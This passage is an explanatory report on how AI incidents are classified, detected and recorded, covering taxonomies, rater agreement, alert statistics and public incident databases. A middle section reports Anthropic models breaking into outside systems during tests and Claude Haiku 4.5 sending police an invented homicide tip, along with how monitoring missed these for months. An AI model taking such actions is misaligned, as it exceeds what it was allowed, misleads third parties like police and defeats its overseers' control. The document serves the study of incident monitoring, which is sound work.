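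The definitions on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page make it possible to fill in that second edition by hand. Its tangible harms are injury, financial loss and physical damage, so Williams's 30 hours in jail do not qualify unless he also lost money or was injured. The arrest would count as a violation of rights, which is an intangible harm. It might also count as differential treatment by race, but CSET tells annotators to record discrimination only on clear evidence, and one false match is not enough to show that the software makes more errors with Black faces. The system's autonomy would be at the third level, in which a person acts on the information it provides.

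A language model assigned MIT's labels, including the subdomain "unequal performance across groups". CSET's rule would leave open whether performance was unequal. Several of the news reports in the record claim that it was, so the model may have taken the claim from them. The claim may well be true, but establishing it requires error rates for each group.

| System | Published label | Label the definitions would support | What is lost |
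|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, second edition | None | Violation of rights; a human decided | Why the match was wrong |
| GMF | Goal: face recognition (known) | The same, with biased training data as a "potential" cause | The officers' part |
| MIT causal | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | The same, though "human" is defensible | That software and officers both contributed |
| MIT domain | Unequal performance across groups | That, overreliance, or lack of robustness | The detention |
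| Severity scale | Not on the incident's page | A rating under civil rights, perhaps also psychological harm | The cause |

GMF's record has a smaller flaw. Its "face recognition" label is correct, but the passage attached as evidence describes a call in which police told Williams to come to the station, and it doesn't mention the software.

Another Detroit case shows that the labels are incomplete. In July 2019 police arrested Michael Oliver after a false match by the same company's software. His case, *Incident 439* in the AI Incident Database, has only the machine-made MIT labels, so a search of GMF's face-recognition category finds Williams but not Oliver. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, 214 of more than 750 incidents had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. In March 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* described the same gap, with most reports containing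 only core details and few people using the taxonomy fields.

### How far people agree

Two trained annotators can read the same news reports and choose different labels. CSET has two people classify each incident independently. Hoffmann and Frase found that annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. One of their examples is a Scottish football match in which an AI camera repeatedly followed a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, and others would call it a harm to the fans or the referee. Better definitions and examples helped, but Paeth and colleagues report that variation remained, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences.

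Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, because raw percentages flatter the annotators. Suppose two people each answer "yes, harm" for 80% of incidents and agree on 80% of them. By chance alone they would agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the largest possible agreement above chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

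Here that is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For ranked scales, quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two ratings, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3.

In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on ten incidents. Their weighted kappa was 0.31 for severity of harm, which is "fair" by the usual convention, and 0.56 for risk level under the EU AI Act, which is "moderate". The severity score is based on 100 ratings, ten for each incident. The risk-level score is based on only ten ratings, so a difference of one or two incidents could be noise, and 0.56 is a rough guide at best. By comparison, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*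 (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, had two coders independently label 150 incidents to test their agreement.

The low agreement on severity matters most when counting severe incidents. If two experts with the same instructions often choose different severity levels, the number of "severe" incidents in a year depends partly on who rated them.

### Labels from a language model

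The tracker covers about 1,600 incidents, more than volunteers have managed to label by hand. In the version Mylius describes, the software called a language model twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarised the reports, identified the harms and assigned MIT's causal and domain labels. In the second, it rated severity from a structured list of those harms, without the original articles, because Mylius had found that commentary in them contributed to errors. The software also stored a short justification for every decision so that people could trace mistakes. Mylius's spot-checks in 2025 suggested that the model's severity ratings were one or two points away from a human's for about 20% of incidents, more often in qualitative categories than in numerical ones.

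The June 2026 study tested eight models against the labels that the two reviewers agreed on after discussion. Several matched or exceeded the level of human agreement on severity, domain and causal labels. The models did much worse on the EU risk level, where four of the eight scored below zero, meaning less agreement than chance would produce. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the models' reasoning and proposed five clarifications to the instructions. With these added, Opus 4.6 reached the level of human agreement on all five classification tasks. It also gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time, compared with 69% for the least consistent model, Haiku 4.5.

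There are three reasons to read "the human level" cautiously. First, the team wrote its clarifications to fix errors on ten incidents and then measured the improvement on the same ten, so the result may not hold for other incidents. The team plans to keep a separate set of human-reviewed incidents to test this. Second, the comparison favours the models, because they are scored against a consensus from which discussion has removed some slips, while each reviewer is scored against the other's first attempt. Third, the human level on severity is only 0.31.

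One of the initiative's pages describes the tracker's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to that between two experts, with an article to follow, but another, *How is AI harming us?*, still states that nobody has completed a systematic validation study. For now, the labels are good enough for finding incidents of a given kind but too uncertain for fine comparisons of severity.

Agreement between raters in other work varies with the task. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), people and a model judged whether reports matched a defined type of harm. For injuries involving self-driving cars, average kappa was 0.69 between model and human and 0.56 between humans. For chatbots, the model-human average was 0.81, but one pair agreed perfectly, which may mean the human rater had seen the model's answers. The paper calls the comparison a sanity check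 because it covered only a few pairs of raters.

Classification remains uncertain even when several models vote. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models vote on which of 20 categories, if any, fitted each of 6,639 incidents. The models could not converge on an answer for some incidents, which the paper treats as a sign that those cases are ambiguous. Of the records, 342 were news-style summaries from AIAAIC, and the rest came from databases of software security flaws. The paper warns that its counts for AI-harm categories rest on weaker measurement.

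Automated labels can also contradict the text beside them. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news about AI incidents. In its entry *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), the summary describes three wrongful arrests, but the explanation of the label states that there was no direct or indirect harm. Someone who downloads only the labels would not see this conflict.

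### One taxonomy or several

A single standard would mainly make incidents easier to compare. A regulator could add up the reports from hospitals, police forces and software firms, and two countries could see whether they have the same problem. A shared vocabulary is also one aim of NIST's draft taxonomy of AI risk, according to *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), which compares existing taxonomies by purpose and audience. Volunteers also have limited time, so applying one taxonomy to all the records may be more useful than applying three to a quarter of them.

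The Williams arrest illustrates the case for using several taxonomies, because no one label covers the false match, the officers' trust in it and the hours in jail. Someone studying police practice also needs different facts from someone repairing the software. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* accordingly hosts the CSET, GMF and MIT taxonomies together and leaves responsibility for each to its contributors. Sidhu and colleagues argue that multiple taxonomies do less damage than conflicting definitions, since one record can use two sets of categories.

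A single taxonomy would not by itself make databases comparable, because they could still define AI harm and gather records differently. Hoffmann and Frase note that two public collections both show steep rises in incidents but very different totals, probably for these two reasons.

It is probably better to classify harm by one standard and cause by several. People can often see at least the tangible harm when they file a report, and laws and public statistics depend on it. The cause is often a guess at that point, and a fixed list would push people to choose one too early. A hospital could record "patient bled" or "no injury, caught by nurse" in the same terms as every other hospital, while its software supplier labelled the fault in whatever way helped its engineers. CSET's design allows something close to this. Each organisation adapts a common core and is meant to document its changes,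 because others can translate the results only if it does.

Allowing more than one label per incident would also make labels easier to choose. The MIT study required models to pick a single domain, and its team suggests scoring the relevance of all seven instead. The Williams arrest could then score highly on discrimination, overreliance and system failure, and would appear in a search for any of them.

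### Categories that age

A taxonomy based on technology can become obsolete quickly. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a list of methods from before the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other" on such a list. The first edition of CSET's taxonomy, from 2021, has a similar weakness. Its annotators recorded whether a system performed "perception", "cognition" or "action", which the AI Incident Database defines as sensing, making decisions and carrying them out. Making a fake video fits none of these well, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

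GMF lets annotators add tags instead of limiting them to a fixed list, and it already had a tag for transformers in 2022. But open tags make comparisons over time unreliable, because an old incident may lack a relevant tag that was created after the incident was annotated. A tag can also become too common to be useful. If nearly every new incident involves a transformer, the transformer tag does little to distinguish them.

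Harm categories last longer than cause categories because a death or a theft of money is the same harm whatever software is involved. Even so, the tracker's list of harms has grown from 10 categories to 13. The old list had no separate category for cases such as a chatbot worsening someone's depression, so psychological harm can't be counted in older incidents unless someone rates them again.

Language models make it much easier to relabel old records under new taxonomies, which Mylius gives as one of his reasons for building the tool. Relabelling depends on keeping the original reports, because an old label alone is not enough to assign a record to a category created later. It also creates a new source of error. The MIT team plans to relabel the whole database with a different model and revised instructions, so the totals may change even if no new incidents are added. Keeping the old labels,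 each with the model version and instructions that produced it, would let readers distinguish changes in the incidents from changes in the labelling.

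## Detecting incidents in deployed systems

A company whose AI system serves millions of people can't read every conversation, so it runs fast automatic checks on all of them and slower checks on a small share, and people handle the cases that remain.

### From the first filter to a person's decision

Judging by Sidhu and colleagues' account of large providers, it would take roughly five steps to detect a public chatbot's answer telling a user to double the dose of a heart drug.

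1. Filters check the conversation as it happens. A classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories such as "dangerous advice" or "no concern", reads the question and the draft answer. The user is waiting, so the check has to be quick and cheap. It can block the answer or flag the conversation for later.
2. Slower classifiers examine the flagged conversations. Nobody is waiting any more, so they can use much more computing power on each one.
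3. At intervals, the company runs other monitors over its collected logs. These can find failures that the fast filters miss, such as the same wrong dose in 300 separate conversations.
4. People report what the software missed. Users press a feedback button, customers complain and employees notice odd results. Some failures reach the company only through the news, which is also where most public databases find them.
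5. Staff carry out triage, which means separating false alarms from real incidents, ranking the real ones by severity and sending each to a team that can deal with it.

The first three steps would miss the problem in the hospital's discharge notes, because filters check for harmful text and these notes are harmful because a sentence is missing. Until somebody builds an automatic check of the notes against the medication chart, only the nurses can catch the omission.

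### Why most alerts are false

If a service has 1,000,000 conversations a day and 10 of them are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. More than 99% of its alerts will be false.

This seems odd for a monitor that is right about 99.9% of conversations. The reason is that harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate on the harmless ones produces far more alerts than there are real cases. In general, if *b* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *w* the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then

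share of alerts that are real = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*w*)

Here *b* is 0.00001, *c* is 0.9 and *w* is 0.001, which gives 0.9%. The table shows what happens when one condition changes.

| Condition | Harmful conversations caught | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor as described | 9 of 10 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Stricter setting: wrongly flags 0.01%, but catches only 60% | 6 of 10 | About 100 | 6% |
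| Second, slower check that keeps 90% of true alerts and 1% of false ones | About 8 of 10 | About 10 | 45% |
| Original monitor, but 1,000 harmful conversations a day | 900 of 1,000 | About 1,000 | 47% |

The second check does far better than the stricter setting, which is why providers use layers of checks. But the figures hold only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both misread dialogue in crime stories as real threats, the second check will remove few of those false alerts.

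Anthropic carried out a search of this kind in 2026, after its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. It ran a simple scan over about 481 million transcripts, the recorded steps of its models' runs, to look for signs of internet access such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude then reviewed these, which would have taken a person more than 70 working years at one minute each. The search found the four known incidents again, one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts.

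The 90% catch rate in the example is hard to measure. The monitor misses one harmful conversation a day among almost a million that it does not flag. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those at random every day would find a missed case about once in three years. Companies therefore have to estimate the catch rate from examples they already know to be harmful, and real cases may look different. The false-alarm rate is much easier to check, since staff can count how many alerts are false.

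### Triage and alert fatigue

If each of the 1,009 alerts took five minutes to check, a company would need more than ten people checking them full-time. Dismissing an alert would be a mistake less than 1% of the time, so these people might start dismissing alerts without reading them properly. This is called alert fatigue, and it can lead people to stop using a monitor even though it works.

Sidhu and colleagues propose that companies merge duplicate alerts, rank the rest and route them automatically. A rule meant to suppress unimportant alerts may also hide the first signs of a new problem, so their guidelines require suppression rules to be auditable and forbid rules that hide severe categories or new kinds of anomaly. They also ask companies to reset alarm thresholds regularly and after major changes such as a model update.

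No single threshold suits every harm. A thousand false alerts a day may be acceptable if the system finds nine users who are planning suicide, but probably not if it finds nine rude answers. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that organisations write down how many false alarms and missed cases they will tolerate, then record how many occur. Missed cases will be undercounted, for the reason given above.

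Triage can also fail because an alert goes to the wrong team. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents from Microsoft's cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers often had to pass generative AI incidents from one team to another. On average, generative AI incidents took about 70% longer to bring under control than incidents in other services (1.12 against 0.65 time units, the length of which Microsoft does not disclose).

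### Incidents that people report first

In the same study, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. The monitors for generative AI also had a higher false alarm rate, 11.0% against 3.8%. So engineers had not simply made these monitors less sensitive, since that should have reduced false alarms.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Almost half of the generative AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for older kinds of software. One monitor in the study raised an alarm when more than 4% of a service's calls to other services failed within an hour. This works well for a crashed server but misses a fluent wrong answer, which counts as a successful call. Users often had to report such answers themselves.

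The 38.3% figure comes from one company's data, which end in early 2024, so the monitors may have improved since. Most of the serious incidents were slowdowns or failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved invalid outputs, so "incident" here mostly means a service fault and seldom an injury to anyone. The figure also leaves out failures that neither a monitor nor a person noticed. It is good evidence that automated monitoring missed many incidents at a company with plenty of engineers, but it doesn't measure the share of AI harms that people detect.

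Complaints miss some failures because people can only report what they notice. The patient who bled, for example, may not know that an AI system drafted the note. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. A jump in complaints is therefore a useful warning, but the number of complaints is a poor estimate of how often a system fails.

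### Three faults behind one complaint

In early August 2025 some users began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains in unusual detail why the company did not start investigating until the end of the month, and why it took longer to find the causes.

Three faults overlapped. From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for very long inputs, which gave worse answers. On 25 August, a faulty setting caused some servers to insert stray characters, such as Thai script in an English answer, or make obvious errors in code. At about the same time, new code for choosing the next word exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. The new code removed a workaround that had masked the bug since December 2024.

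The first fault initially affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers caused many more requests to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message misrouted, and a user who reached a wrong server tended to stay on it. Some people therefore had repeated problems while others saw nothing wrong, so their reports contradicted each other.

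Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. It gives two reasons why its evaluations did not show the problems users were reporting. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can make an error and still reach the right answer. The evaluations were also noisy, meaning that their scores varied by chance.

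A rough calculation shows that chance variation in test scores can hide a fault that affects few requests. If misrouted answers scored 20 percentage points lower than normal ones, a fault in 0.8% of requests would lower the average score by only 0.16 points. On a test with 1,000 fresh questions and a usual score of 80%, chance alone typically moves the result by about 1.3 points. The fault would not have been detectable from that score, although a user whose requests kept going to a bad server would have noticed it quickly.

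The compiler bug was hard to pin down even for engineers who suspected it. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed depending on whether debugging tools were on. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's server change, which looked like ordinary maintenance.

Anthropic's privacy controls slowed the diagnosis further. The engineers needed examples of bad answers to reproduce the faults, but they could not freely open conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Users helped them separate the three faults by reporting specific changes or supplying examples.

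Engineers reversed the stray-character setting on 2 September and corrected the routing two days later, 30 days after the routing fault began. Anthropic then promised more sensitive evaluations, better tools for investigating user reports, and quality tests that run continuously on the live service. The live tests are probably the most important, because the routing error arose in the live service and no pre-release test of the model would have caught it. They evidently did not solve the whole problem, because Anthropic had similar trouble with the Claude Code complaints in the spring of 2026.

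### A false tip that nobody noticed for 72 days

In 2025, Anthropic had unhappy users who could complain, but nobody was in a position to do so when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented homicide tip during a test. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the message, in which the writer claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal, the page described no suspect, and the model left the optional name and contact fields blank.

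According to a police statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), the model submitted the tip on 18 July 2026, and Anthropic said it discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September. Anthropic notified the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The White House also said these incidents were discovered in late September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

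Anthropic's own account supports the claim that the event occurred. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website among four kinds of unintended behaviour, and states that the company notified each government agency involved. The passages in The Pulse of NH add the model's name, its task and its instructions. The 72-day figure, however, comes from the police's account of what Anthropic told them.

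Apart from a review of the transcripts, the usual layers of detection had little chance of catching the tip. The police website's spam filter stopped it, so no detective read it and wondered who had sent it. The form went through normally, so a monitor had no error message to pick up. The model's instructions had not ruled out submitting forms, so an automatic check for forbidden actions could easily have passed it.

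Anthropic was slow to carry out such reviews. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress noted that one of the earlier break-ins, from April 2026, had gone undetected for about three months. The company started reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The members saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. Their reading is hostile, but it fits the dates, since OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review.

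The review also missed a fourth break-in, from January, because it left out a set of transcripts from tests that turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found the omission in August, about seven months after the break-in, while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

After discovering the false tip, Anthropic stopped the test that had produced it and later cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. It also built tools to detect and block such actions. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that the tools blocked all the reported cases in a test. This is a weak result because the company already knew about those cases. The test doesn't show how the tools would handle a new kind of action or how often they would block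 harmless ones.

### The barriers that NIST found

Both cases come from one company, which publishes more about its failures than most. NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, gives a broader view. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal specialists, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 people from industry, research and elsewhere. From these workshops and a review of 87 papers, they drew six categories of monitoring, shown below with examples from the invented hospital.

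| Category | What it measures | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Omitted warnings per 10,000 notes |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistently available | Delays and failed requests |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Whether nurses still check every note |
| Security | Weakness to attack and misuse | Hidden instructions in a scanned letter |
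| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Whether patient data leave the hospital |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Readmissions across all hospitals with the assistant |

Workshop participants discussed human factors more, and security less, than the papers did. Rao and colleagues take this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected human factors. The hospital case suggests why neglecting them would matter. If the nurses came to trust the assistant and checked fewer notes, more errors would reach patients, but the assistant's error rate and the other technical measures would stay the same.

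A large barrier to monitoring functionality is the lack of correct answers to compare with. Nobody has written a correct version of each discharge note, so software can't count the wrong ones by comparison. Participants also said that organisations need a baseline and a threshold at which a change should trigger a review. Even with both, small changes are hard to detect. If the hospital knew that the assistant's normal rate was exactly 2 omissions per 10,000 notes, it would expect 8 in the 40,000 notes after the update. Chance alone would produce at least 12, the actual number, about 11% of the time. An alarm set to go off by chance no more than 5% of the time would have required 14 omissions.

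Besides cost and privacy, participants named barriers that apply to every kind of monitoring: a lack of trained staff, a lack of trusted standards for how to monitor, systems that change faster than organisations can adapt, and the fact that much of the relevant information is proprietary. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so their developers cannot see how people use them or withdraw them after discovering a fault.

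The report is a good guide to what practitioners worry about, but not to how often each barrier prevents an incident from being detected. Its workshop quotations are opinions from people who chose to attend, and its literature search stopped in June 2025. Both Anthropic cases came later, but they fit several of its entries, particularly noisy measurement and the conflict with privacy.

### What developers publish about their monitoring

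Companies' own policies might show which of them monitor well. Sidhu and colleagues compared the public safety frameworks of 11 developers, including Amazon, Google DeepMind and xAI, and marked each practice as explicitly present, absent or too vague to tell.

Eight of the 11 companies clearly offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. Seven describe monitoring users, and six describe monitoring what their models produce, while the other five mention output monitoring only in general terms. Six have a clear channel for reporting problems, and about half describe a dedicated process for responding to incidents. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly describe ways to follow their technology downstream. Microsoft sells customers a monitoring tool, and NVIDIA describes watermarks that help people trace a model's output. A hospital that uses a model through a software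 firm needs help with this downstream tracking, because the firm and the model company see different parts of the same failure.

The comparison covers what companies write, and Sidhu and colleagues stress that it does not show the full scope of the companies' internal practices. Meta got no clear marks, but its framework mostly concerns risk assessment before release, so this is little evidence of what its staff do afterwards. Anthropic got clear marks for output monitoring and reporting channels, but its model's message to the police went unnoticed for 72 days because it came from an internal test. The marks don't measure how fast a company detects failures or how many it misses.

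A better measure would be the average time from the start of an incident to its detection. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that organisations set a target for this, in proportion to the risk, and call in outside auditors or take similar steps when they exceed it. Companies could also publish the average, but readers would have to treat it with suspicion because it includes only the incidents that a company has found. Anthropic's average got worse in 2026 because the company searched more thoroughly, whereas a company that never searched its old logs could report an excellent figure.

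### Which records to keep

Once someone notices an incident, explaining it depends on whether enough evidence remains. In their proposed guidelines, Sidhu and colleagues recommend several kinds of record, each of which intrudes on privacy differently.

| Record | Use after an incident | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Shows what the system was asked and what it did | Anything a user typed, including medical details |
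| Model version, settings and time of each request | Links failures to a change | Usually little, but times can help identify a person |
| An agent's actions and permissions | Gives the order of events | Accounts, files and websites that the agent used |
| Dated history of updates, safeguards and approvals | Shows what the company changed and who agreed | Mainly the company's own decisions |
| Complaints and corrections | Show how the failure looked to users | The identity of the person who complained |
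| Number of people affected, severity and duration | Shows how large the incident was | Little, if the company keeps only totals |

Sidhu and colleagues also want the records stored so that tampering can be detected and every access is logged. The records are hard to collect because one request may pass through several companies' computers. Rao and colleagues write that, with groups of AI agents, delays between machines also make it impossible to capture what every agent was doing at one moment.

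Full records are worth keeping because nobody knows in advance which details will matter. Anthropic used the transcript of the false tip to judge, provisionally, that its model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. A log entry such as "form submitted" would not have been enough. Keeping only the flagged conversations wouldn't work either, since investigators often need the ones a monitor missed.

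The case against keeping full records of a chatbot's conversations is that they contain details of users' illnesses, debts and marriages, which staff could misuse and thieves could steal. Removing names gives only partial protection, because attackers can sometimes identify people from the remaining details. Rao and colleagues point out that privacy law or promises to business customers may also prevent one company from passing its logs to another.

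The two sides conflict less than they seem to, because different failures require different evidence. To find the August 2025 routing error, engineers mainly needed to know which server had handled each bad answer, which they could have recorded without storing any of the user's words. A missing blood-thinner warning would be visible only in the text of the conversation. A sensible policy would keep technical details about every request for a long time and conversation text for a shorter time, but keep the text longer if a monitor flags the conversation or a user reports it. When reporting a problem, users could agree to let engineers read the conversation.

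The hard choice is how long to keep the rest of the text. A company that deleted everything after 30 days would have lost the evidence of the false tip, which took 72 days to find, and of the January break-in, which took about seven months. But that evidence was in transcripts of the company's own tests, and Asianet Newsable reports that, as far as Anthropic knows, none of the cases in its October report involved customer data. A company has little reason to delete test transcripts early. A short limit on keeping customers' conversations will sometimes destroy the only evidence of a harm, but it may still be the right choice for a service where people discuss their health.

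The hospital is in an easier position because it must keep patient records anyway. It could store each draft with the nurse's correction and send the software firm only the date, the model version and the type of omission. The firm could ask for any note it needed, and the hospital could remove the patient's details before sending it.

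## Public databases of AI incidents

Most evidence about an AI failure stays inside the organisations involved, so outsiders usually learn about failures from the news. Three public collections turn that news into records: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC Repository. When Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database in 2018, he expected companies and governments to contribute their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that this has not happened in the way he hoped. The collections therefore depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover.

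### How a news story becomes a record

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database. Most reports are news articles, and some are court filings, academic papers or social media posts. An editor decides what to do with each one, following the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The report has to describe a specific event involving an identifiable AI system, and show some harm or near harm that the system helped to cause. To judge the system's role, the editor asks whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. At least one source must support the essential facts.

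The editor also searches for an existing record of the event and, if there is one, adds the new article to it. Otherwise the editor creates an incident with its own number, date and short description. One incident can therefore have many reports, and in spring 2026 there were about four for every incident.

The OECD uses software to find and classify incidents in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". The monitor takes the events that mention AI, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models also classify the individual articles, and if these labels disagree with the event's label,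 the event gets the most common label. Another model writes the title and summary from three articles and checks whether the event matches an existing record.

The OECD's monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that it will probably treat later ones as a separate event. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator opens an investigation two months later, the AI Incident Database treats the regulator's notice as another report on the same incident, but the OECD's monitor could easily list it as a second entry.

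Sidhu and colleagues note that the AIAAIC Repository also accepts public submissions. When Turri and Dzombak compared the databases in 2022, AIAAIC's records listed the year, country, sector, operator and purpose of a system and the issues it raised. The records had no field for the cause of the harm, so they were more useful for finding cases than for explaining them.

### Size and growth

| Collection | Who selects the records | Size |
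|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Members of the public submit, editors decide | Highest incident number 1828, mid-November 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Language models, from a news feed | About 18,935 incidents and hazards, November 2026 |
| AIAAIC Repository | Open to public submissions | More than 850 entries, 2022 |

The highest incident number in the AI Incident Database slightly overstates how many incidents it contains, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates. The database holds more reports than incidents. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) put the number of reports at over 5,000 in January, and the talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) put it at 6,173 by mid-May.

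The database is growing faster than it was a year ago. It added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup*, a quarterly review by one of the database's editors (Atherton, 2026). It added 109 in the next three months and 148 from May to July. By mid-November, the incident numbering had risen by another 210.

Atherton warns against reading such growth as a rise in harm. In the summer of 2026, reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election led him to search the local press and work backwards. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Because that count reflects how thoroughly one editor searched there, it can't show whether Kosovo has more deepfakes than its neighbours.

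The OECD's collection is also growing quickly. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, counted 14,530 entries earlier in 2026, so the November total is about 30% higher. The collection is also roughly ten times the size of the AI Incident Database, partly because it includes hazards and applies that label broadly. On 10 November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed as hazards a forecast that AI could cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. The monitor counted a survey of American workers whom employers had replaced with AI and then asked back as a single incident, and did the same with the accidental deletion of one law professor's lecture notes.

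### What the editors find hard

Paeth and colleagues, who work on the AI Incident Database and its taxonomies, reviewed its first 750 or so incidents and described the cases that fitted badly into the database. Some incidents are hard to date. For example, the Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty part entered the process, and just as hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. Each record still needs a date, so under the 2026 guide, editors use the date of the event or, failing that, the date of the earliest harm. They use the date of a lawsuit or a news report only if they can't establish either.

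When a system fails repeatedly, editors must decide how many records to create. For these cases, the database defines a "variant" as a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident, a similar cause and a similar harm. Editors can apply this definition when they know the cause, but Paeth and colleagues point out that reports of self-driving crashes often lack the technical details needed to tell one from another. For coordinated campaigns, the guide says editors may create one record for the campaign and another for a notable event within it, and one article can support both. This helps people who are searching for cases, but anyone adding up the records will count some harm twice.

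Some harms affect society without an identifiable victim. In 2020 YouTube's recommendation system reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. No single viewer was clearly injured, but the editors included the case because of the possible damage to public debate. Under the current guide, which seems stricter, a study that reports only a general pattern counts as an "issue", the database's term for a possible harm not yet tied to an event.

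Paeth and colleagues consider uncertainty about the facts of AI incidents unavoidable. Editors who work from news reports rarely know which model was involved or how many people it affected. The company may not know either, if it kept poor logs or if customers altered the system. Sometimes nobody can determine whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Mandatory reporting would reduce these gaps but not close them. Paeth and colleagues argue that aviation and cybersecurity learned from incomplete reports and that AI can do the same, provided the records state what is uncertain.

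The database marks unconfirmed claims mainly through wording. Its editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" unless a company has admitted the event or a court or regulator has made a finding. For example, the title "ChatGPT Was Alleged to Have Aided Planning of Florida State University Mass Shooting" records that somebody made the allegation. A chart that counts this incident as an AI harm treats the allegation as established.

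CSET's wording for near misses could exclude the 13 omissions that nurses caught at the hypothetical hospital. Atherton and McGregor's guide might exclude them too. It requires that something independent of the system prevented the injury, but it allows "AI system" to include the people and routines around the software, so a nurse's routine check could count as a built-in safeguard that worked. The guide also normally excludes errors that never leave private drafting.

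### Which harms get in and which do not

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public database as a series of filters. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record of it and tell someone who will report it. The people who run the database then have to pick up the report and decide that it fits their definition. Biases at these stages multiply. If each of the six filters let through half the cases that reached it, only 1 in 64 would enter the database.

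Public databases are most likely to record incidents that are sudden, dramatic and clearly about AI, with a victim who speaks English and can complain publicly, such as a fatal crash involving a self-driving car. At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having described the problem.

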